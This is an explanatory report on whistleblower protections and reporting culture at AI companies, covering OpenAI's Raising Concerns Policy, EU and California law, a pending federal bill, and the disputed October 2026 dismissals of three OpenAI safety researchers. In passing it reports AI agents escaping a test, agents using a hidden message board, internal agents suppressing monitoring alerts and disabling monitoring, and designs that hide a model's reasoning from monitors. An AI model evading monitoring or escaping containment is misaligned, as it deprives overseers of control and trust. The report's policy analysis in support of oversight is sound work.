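- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them, and understand the framework.
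- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports appropriately.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes it easy to find.
- The company doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

This list is broader than Edmondson's concept. It covers fear, futility and the incentives that Widder and colleagues emphasise. It addresses futility by requiring the company to act on reports. The kind team leader's department would do well on the survey but fail that requirement.

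The measure is much weaker as an enforceable rule. The seven signs are examples joined by "and/or", so a company could lack one of them and still argue that its culture is healthy. Providers can also decline to sign the Code and show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

Edmondson's studies showed that a low number of reports or a good company-wide survey average can hide fear. A regulator would learn more by asking for the survey results team by team, then picking twenty old reports and tracing who read each one, what they decided and whether the sender got an answer.

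## Reporting channels and legal protection for staff

The EU Code lists both psychological safety and protection from retaliation as signs of a healthy risk culture. A company can have either without the other, because psychological safety is a belief held by staff, while protection is an enforceable rule, such as a law that lets a dismissed employee win her job back.

The overseers under the kind team leader feel safe, but the bank's executives could still dismiss one of them for reporting the payslip fault to a regulator. If no law covers her report, her colleagues' goodwill won't get her job back. Legal protection isn't enough by itself either, because a law can't make colleagues welcome bad news.

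Staff may not be able to enforce their company's own reporting policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains that such a policy creates enforceable rights only if it explicitly grants them and the employment contract doesn't take them away. US technology companies usually hire people "at will", so managers have wide discretion to dismiss them.

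### What a sound channel contains

Suppose an overseer has twice told the head of lending about the payslip fault, and he has told her to drop it. She wants to report both the fault and his response. She needs a reporting channel and a clear statement of who may use it and for what. Whoever receives the report should log it with a date, so that nobody can quietly lose it.

An employee who reports a risk may want to stay anonymous. Software can hide their name while letting an investigator send them questions, but the details in the report may still identify them. If only five people at a bank re-read refused loan applications, and only one of them has complained about payslips, the head of lending will guess who wrote a report about payslips. The reporting channel therefore has to keep both the name and the contents from him, and the bank has to forbid retaliation in case he works out who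 wrote it.

The investigator shouldn't answer to the head of lending, and should know enough about lending software to recognise the fault. Company lawyers are a common but awkward choice. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group that AIWI quotes, warns that these lawyers must act in the company's best interest and don't have to pass complaints to the government. The investigator also has to tell the overseer what happened with her report, because otherwise she can't know whether anyone investigated it carefully or even read it.

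She also needs a reporting channel that bypasses anyone with a stake in the outcome. A complaint about the chief executive should go to the board. If the board does nothing, or she doesn't trust it, she should be able to go to a regulator without asking the bank's permission.

There is some evidence that such channels help. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites a 2020 study from George Washington University, which analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is only an association, and well-run firms may have both more reports and fewer scandals. But it fits the pattern in the hospital units, where few reports did not necessarily mean few problems.

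AIWI nevertheless warns that reporting inside the company may increase a person's risk of retaliation. It cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure alone doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier, because most people report internally first. Suppose 1,000 people raise concerns, 950 of them internally, and 100 suffer retaliation, including 90 who reported internally. About 9% of the internal reporters then suffer retaliation, compared with 20% of the other 50 people.

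The legal part of AIWI's warning is stronger. The US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so the act does not protect an employee who told only her boss.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

AI companies began to publish their policies after a dispute over what former staff could say. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that his refusal put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

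In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements silenced them, and said ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They wanted a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

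In July insiders raised concerns that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such reports, and published a three-page reporting policy that October. The dispute doesn't explain all of OpenAI's reporting channels, however, because OpenAI (2026) dates its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, to April 2024, two months before the letter.

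### OpenAI's policy of January 2026

The current Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026), dated 12 January 2026, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Some of the people who signed the letter had already left, but the policy mentions former employees only in an appendix on the EU, where the law requires it.

Staff can report misconduct, meaning a breach of the law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policy. They can also report an "AI safety concern", a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. For example, a tester who thinks a model's safeguards are too weak can report this even if nobody has broken a rule.

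OpenAI staff can report misconduct to a manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or several other teams. The company prefers that they raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion, but they can take them to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. The Integrity Line accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance reply to the sender. OpenAI says it cannot access the technical data that might identify an anonymous sender.

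After that, OpenAI handles misconduct and safety concerns differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, gathers documents and interviews people, and promises an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some cases, such as harassment, it may contact the person who made the report again 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask about retaliation.

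When someone raises a safety concern, Compliance and subject experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. The policy's new timelines, which AIWI praises, appear only in the procedure for misconduct, under which a tester who reports a colleague's fraud can expect to hear back within 30 days.

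An investigator can establish whether someone broke an expenses rule, but experts may disagree in good faith about whether a safeguard is strong enough. That is a fair reason for OpenAI to use a different procedure, but it doesn't explain the missing deadline.

OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as deliberately isolating someone, and may dismiss people who retaliate. The ban doesn't cover "honest feedback or performance management". A company needs an exception like this, or poor workers could avoid discipline by filing a report. But many disputes are likely to start there, because a manager who wants to punish someone can write a bad review and call it honest feedback.

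Staff may go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling OpenAI, but the company lists media leaks as misconduct. It also treats taking documents outside its IT system as theft unless the law protects the act. An employee therefore needs to know exactly what the law protects before copying an internal test result to back up a warning, which is a good reason to follow AIWI's advice and see an independent lawyer first.

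AIWI considers this the most comprehensive policy that any frontier AI company has published. In a preliminary review, it judged that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it had called critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so it is unclear how much difference they made. AIWI's remaining complaints include:

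- no binding language that would let staff enforce the promises
- no details to show that Compliance is independent of Legal, HR and the executives
- no way to appeal, or to go directly to the board's safety committee after a disappointing answer
- no figures on how many people use the channel or what happens to them

None of the six AI developers that AIWI rated publishes the outcomes of reports, which matters because staff may not trust the reporting channel. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors at frontier AI companies, and reports that many didn't know about or understand their company's system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI gives no numbers, and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk to it. A company could check its own channel by publishing how many reports it receives, how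 long they take to handle, and how many of the people who sent them still work there a year later. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published some statistics on whistleblowing cases.

In May 2026, four months after OpenAI's policy took effect, one of the company's teams saw agents using a message board. The team could have reported this to Compliance, but the policy only asks staff to raise safety concerns that ordinary discussion isn't resolving. A team that saw no danger in the message board would have had no reason to report it.

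### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic published a reporting policy after OpenAI did. AIWI describes Anthropic's policy as addressing failures to comply with the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety commitments. This gives staff a definite standard to hold the company to. But Anthropic writes that standard and can change it, and a channel limited to those commitments would exclude any danger they don't mention.

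Anthropic's internal rules seem to be broader, judging by what it told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. In a survey in late 2025, the institute asked developers about their whistleblowing policies. The Chinese company Z.ai declined to answer that part. The other four gave these answers:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
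| Is the policy public? | Yes | Not yet | Yes, citing Google's code of conduct | No |
| Does it cover safety concerns that break no specific policy? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anonymous reports | Technical protection and confidentiality promises | Technical protection and confidentiality promises | Technical protection | Allowed, no technical measures specified |
| Protection for reports to outsiders | Full | Full | Full | Regulators only |
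| Set penalties for people who retaliate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Set procedure for investigating retaliation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Concrete remedies for the victim | No | No | No | No |

The companies wrote these descriptions themselves, and some are generous. The question about outsiders listed regulators, journalists and civil society groups as examples. OpenAI chose "full" protection, but its explanatory note mentions only government agencies. Google DeepMind counted its policy as public, but AIWI, which looks for the full reporting procedure, did not.

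For some of the other questions, only three of the four companies gave answers. Two of those three had no deadlines for dealing with reports, though OpenAI has since partly fixed this. Two of the three also had agreements that could limit what staff tell the public, but not what they tell regulators.

xAI's narrow scope would exclude the warnings in the 2024 letter, whose authors feared risks that weren't illegal. The last row of the table is a problem at all four companies. A policy can threaten a vengeful manager with dismissal and still leave the person he drove out without a job or compensation. For those, she would probably have to rely on the law.

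### California's SB 53

California was the first US state to pass whistleblower protection specifically for AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

SB 53 applies only to developers of the most advanced models, so it doesn't protect an overseer at the bank. Even there, it protects only "covered employees", whose work involves dealing with critical safety risks. A payroll clerk at an AI company who came across an alarming test result might not be covered. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, defined employees more broadly. OpenAI doesn't restrict who can use its anonymous channel for these concerns, and AIWI takes this as a sign that the company treats all its employees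 as covered.

SB 53 also limits protection to warnings about catastrophic danger and reports that a developer has broken the Act itself. Sayidali and colleagues summarise catastrophic danger as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's policy directs staff to the California Attorney General's hotline for both kinds of report.

Developers covered by these rules must offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it during the investigation. They must also tell officers and directors about reports every quarter and remind staff of their rights every year. AIWI found the anonymous channel in OpenAI's policy but no commitment to the monthly updates, quarterly reports or yearly reminder. OpenAI may do all three in practice, but employees who don't know about the monthly updates won't complain if they don't receive them.

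### EU protection

The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. As OpenAI's EU appendix sets out, it covers current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and people who help someone make a report. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The extension should have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. In late 2025, the EU launched a tool for sending concerns securely to its AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

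The Directive lets a person report directly to a competent authority, but it protects her for going public, including to the press, only in limited circumstances. She must either have already reported the problem and seen no appropriate action within the legal time limits, or reasonably believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that going to the authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

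An overseer at a European bank would have to find a breach of the law to report. The AI Act's high-risk duties won't bind her employer until December 2027, so the payslip fault may not violate any of them before then. She might have a stronger case under data protection law, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. Transformer makes a similar point about the United States, where financial whistleblower laws might protect AI staff who can connect their concern to an existing rule. Making that connection is easier for people with good lawyers than for an overseer with a log of three strange files.

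### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a federal AI whistleblower bill in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would cover current and former employees of AI companies, and independent contractors. They would need a reasonable belief, but not proof, to report security lapses that might let others steal AI technology, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public.

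Staff could take these warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, according to Legisletter's unofficial summary, *S. 1792*. Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it didn't act, sue in federal court. They could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no contract could make them give up these rights. The bill would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep such disputes out of court.

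Double back pay sounds generous, but it depends on winning. Suppose an employee loses a year's pay and has a probability p of proving retaliation. On average she recovers

2 × p years of pay,

so she breaks even only if p is at least one half. The sum leaves out reinstatement, which helps her, and legal fees and years of waiting, which don't. Retaliation is often hard to prove, as the disputes over the 2026 dismissals show. An employee who also lost shares worth many times her salary would need far more than double pay to come out even.

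In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a policy analysis from AIWI and another nonprofit, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) judge that the bill already meets most of the requirements for strong legislation. They propose amendments to who and what it covers, and to its penalties, remedies and reporting channels.

The whistleblower bill was still pending on 5 November 2026. In June Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In late September Grassley tried and failed to pass the original bill in the Senate by unanimous consent. Any single senator can block a measure brought this way, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill* explains in a report on a different bill.

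If neither version passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to start again in the next one. Democrats will then hold majorities in both houses, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That needn't hurt a bill with sponsors in both parties, but the bill may have to compete with many other AI proposals.

### Risks that break no law

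The complaint in the 2024 letter still holds in most of the United States. Federal law generally protects private-sector staff only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states protect only reports that someone has broken the law, and Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception. They find it unclear whether the law would have protected a hypothetical OpenAI employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. SB 53 might well not have protected her, since a break-in at one company is unlikely to kill 50 people or cost $1 billion.

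The federal bill would fill much of this gap by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger even when nobody has broken a law. Federal employees have had the same standard for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts haven't interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe. The word "specific" could still exclude some useful warnings. For example, OpenAI's testers couldn't have said much more than that the GPT-4o update felt slightly off. Iskander Haykel, an analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, also told Transformer that a law framed around public health might not clearly cover newer risks, such as highly persuasive AI systems.

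A protected warning also has to reach someone with the power to act on it. In a December letter, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups argued that the bill would fulfil its potential only if the country had meaningful AI laws. The Justice Department can do little about a danger that is legal, so even a protected report could be futile.

Companies have a serious objection to protecting reports of any danger. It is fairly clear whether someone broke a law, but an employee who lost an argument over a product launch could describe almost any risk as substantial. According to Transformer, executives fear letting staff release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. OpenAI forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, citing US national security as one reason. Even an honest description of how agents escaped from a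 test could help someone repeat the escape.

This objection is much stronger against publication than against a confidential report to the government. According to Legisletter's summary, the federal bill would not protect an employee who sent a model's code to a newspaper. It seems the bill also would not protect someone in Kokotajlo's position who wanted to warn the public. Lawmakers can therefore allow warnings about a wide range of dangers while restricting who may receive them. They could also protect the disclosure of only what a person needs to reveal, since an employee can report that agents escaped without handing over the code that let them out.

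Since 2016, US trade secrets law has shielded people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law. Congress could extend the shield to reports of substantial and specific dangers. It would then have to ensure that officials could receive such reports safely and read them promptly. An inbox like the one at Services Australia, which staff checked once a day, would be unsuitable for urgent warnings or company secrets.

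## Confidentiality, dismissal and resignation at AI companies

Suppose an overseer at the bank wants a second opinion before she reports a problem with the system, so she sends three applicants' payslips to a friend who studies lending software. She has exposed customers' private data, and the bank may punish her for it. But she also keeps complaining about payslips, and the head of lending may be glad to see her go. If the bank fires her, her colleagues won't know what she sent, only that the system's loudest critic lost her job.

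This problem is harder at AI companies, because a warning can itself reveal confidential information. A researcher who fears that a new model design will hide the model's reasoning can hardly explain this to an outsider without describing the design. Secrecy can also help safety, since a rival that learns of a powerful but opaque design may copy it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety and on making models follow human intentions. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

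According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed over the summer that AI companies agree not to adopt designs that prevent people from reading a model's chain of thought. The Journal also reported that Korbak objected internally that METR might not get enough access. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", but worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

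Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security team questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher then at Redwood Research, of passing secrets to the press. They found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him on the app Signal. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

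The three gave these accounts of what OpenAI told them:

| | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply | OpenAI's public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | Signal wasn't approved, but wasn't the only reason |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets first | The same |
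| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself wasn't a problem |

The three AI safety researchers whom OpenAI fired deny sharing confidential information outside the company and call its reasons for firing them a pretext. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

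OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR each had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company said the breach went further than the researchers' letter describes and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

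The researchers have answered the accusations they know about, but OpenAI says there are others, which it won't describe. Zvi, who writes the blog thezvi, quotes a post in which Balesni, identifying himself as an OpenAI employee, put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. These posts help OpenAI's case, because a company that punished every critic probably wouldn't have tolerated them. But it might accept gloomy opinions and still resent staff who argue for giving outsiders more access.

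### The letter and what followed it

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its September promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside ones. They also asked OpenAI to set clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations and to share the letter widely inside the company.

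A research leader had already told staff that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. The next day OpenAI said publicly that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that the whole industry, itself included, needed to commit to monitorability. Zvi welcomes these statements but points out that OpenAI would have expressed support whether it meant it or not, so its later actions are better evidence.

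On 16 November OpenAI announced the first four embedded assessments in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This partly meets the first request, although thezvi argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the access employees have. The arrangements include a protocol for discussions with employees, so staff dealing with those four organisations have some written guidance. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published similar rules for other conversations, such as when a researcher wants to discuss a draft with a friend at another nonprofit.

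On the same day, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The attorney general also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure suggests that the three were right to worry about monitoring in general, but it doesn't show why they lost their jobs, since someone with a sound concern can still break a confidentiality rule.

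### Two earlier disputes

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. *OpenAI #8*, a 2024 post on Zvi's blog, describes the account Aschenbrenner later gave. The main official reason was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He had also taken a memo about the company's security to the board, and he said OpenAI told him the memo was why it fired him rather than warning him. OpenAI later told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

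If Aschenbrenner's account is right, sharing the document gave OpenAI grounds to punish him and the memo made the punishment harsher. To test this, an inquiry would have to establish both whether he shared the document and whether OpenAI would have dismissed an employee who shared the same thing but had raised no concerns.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a vice-president responsible for product policy who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that the stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation false, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

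Wang and Zvi both see the October dismissals as part of a pattern. Repeated disputes are a good reason to look harder at the next one, but they are weaker evidence that any particular dismissal was unfair. A company with thousands of employees will sometimes dismiss a critic for ordinary reasons, and the press rarely covers undisputed dismissals.

### Telling retaliation from enforcement

Written reasons help because a company that records them at the time can't easily change them later. Korbak says he got nothing in writing, and all three say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. OpenAI's public statements don't contradict this. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private, which explains why it told the public so little, but not why it would withhold the reasons from the researchers themselves. What is public on this point favours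 the researchers, though OpenAI may have wanted to protect its methods of tracing leaks, or its lawyers may have preferred to put little on paper.

Equal treatment is more informative but much harder to check from outside. Suppose 40 employees of an AI company have sent outsiders disappearing messages, ten of the 40 are outspoken critics, and the company dismisses three people, all of them critics. If the company had picked three of the 40 at random, the chance that all three would be critics is about 1%. That figure is weaker evidence of unequal treatment than it looks, because people who worry about safety also talk more to outside safety groups. If only 12 employees had contacts of the kind that concerned the company, and ten of those were critics, the chance of picking three critics at random from the 12 is about 55%.

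Nobody outside OpenAI knows either set of numbers, so this test can't be applied using public information. Korbak says disappearing messages are basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, so many of his colleagues may have used them. OpenAI questioned other people in the same investigation, but the public doesn't know what they had done or whether they kept their jobs.

The timing fits both versions. OpenAI dismissed the researchers a few weeks after a damaging leak and about a week after it examined their phones, as expected if it was enforcing its rules. The dismissals also came about five weeks after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, and after months of argument about monitoring. The three raised concerns so often that they could have pointed to a recent one whenever OpenAI dismissed them. The timing is more informative in Aschenbrenner's case, because OpenAI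 dismissed him six months after he shared the document, though it might have discovered the document late.

An independent reviewer could read the policies and the evidence from the phones, compare the three with colleagues who had done similar things, and publish a conclusion without revealing any secrets. OpenAI's own security team investigated the October case, and the company has announced no outside review. The public doesn't know whether any directors examined the decision before or after it was made. A reviewer would also have to let staff speak in confidence. The investigation after OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in 2023 gave employees no way to do so, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

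It is also uncertain whether the rules were clear beforehand. OpenAI says they were, but the researchers' request for guidance suggests they found them vague. Permission to have a conversation doesn't necessarily cover the app used for it, but if Balesni had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and Korbak was supposed to talk to METR, either might have assumed that Signal was acceptable too. Wang's case is more puzzling because OpenAI says her access to the executive's email wasn't itself a problem, but hasn't explained what was. To judge whether the rules were clear, an outsider would need their wording and some idea of what managers usually allowed.

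### Why staff may fall silent either way

Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when punishing one person discourages others from speaking. Korbak's evidence is second-hand, and he is in dispute with the company. Zvi observed that people at OpenAI had not commented publicly on the dismissals, but they could have been afraid, told not to comment, or satisfied that the company was right.

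Even so, a chilling effect is likely, and it doesn't require colleagues to be convinced that OpenAI retaliated. The earlier model, which weighs the expected gain from speaking up against the expected loss, shows why. Suppose an employee values a correction at 100 points and has a 20% chance of being heard, so her expected gain is 20. Losing her job would cost her 1,000. She thinks that speaking up carries a 1% risk of dismissal if the company is only enforcing its rules, and a 5% risk if it punishes critics. If q is the probability she gives to the second explanation, her expected loss is

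1,000 × (0.01 + 0.04q) = 10 + 40q.

She falls silent once q passes 25%. An employee who thought it 70% likely that the company had acted properly would still keep quiet.

The numbers are invented, but they help explain why OpenAI's assurances may not be enough. Staff who can't see the evidence have to guess, and even a moderate suspicion can silence them. Clear rules would help even if suspicion remained, because some of the risk comes from breaking them by accident. OpenAI said it would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Staff would find this easier to believe if it described, without names, the mistakes it had forgiven.

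If OpenAI had surveyed its safety teams anonymously before October, it could also measure the effect by repeating the same questions now and comparing the answers team by team. Counting the concerns they raise would be less informative, as with the error reports from the hospital units.

### Leaving, or speaking together

An employee who resigns can speak about risks without fear of dismissal. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September 2026, soon after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack. He warned publicly that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. His resignation got the attention of lawmakers and others outside the AI field.

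Coxon could give that warning without revealing how any model worked. But when someone resigns, the company loses the person who noticed the danger, and she can no longer see what happens next. If an overseer at the bank resigns over the payslips, she can describe last month's files to a journalist or regulator, but she can't check whether the provider has fixed the fault.

A former employee who owns shares may lose money if the public believes his warning. This makes him more credible, but it also gives him a reason to soften his criticism. Zvi's *AI #195* notes that in November, the week Anthropic went public, Coxon pledged to donate his equity. If he does, he will no longer have that financial reason to soften his criticism.

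Staff can also speak out together without leaving. In July 2026, after the attack, more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Wang put the number at 1,386 and guessed this was 8–10% of all employees at frontier AI companies. For comparison, the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had 13 signatories, and Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that about half were anonymous.

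A company would find it hard to punish so many people, and the signatories didn't have to reveal any secrets. They also asked for something their employers could support, because a company that would fall behind by slowing down alone keeps much the same position if every company slows down. In September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed the idea of pacing. People who signed in July couldn't have counted on this, and an executive who supports an idea hasn't promised to protect everyone who argues for it. Wang signed and said so publicly, and OpenAI dismissed her a few months later, although nothing public links the two events.

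Perhaps only a dozen people know that a particular design hides a model's reasoning, far fewer than the thousand who might agree that AI is moving too fast. They can't rely on large numbers for protection, and they are much more likely to need confidential details to explain the danger. They could still sign a joint report to someone inside the company who is already allowed to see the design. The bank's five overseers could likewise send the payslip log to the chief risk officer under all their names, so that the head of lending couldn't single out whoever noticed the fault first.
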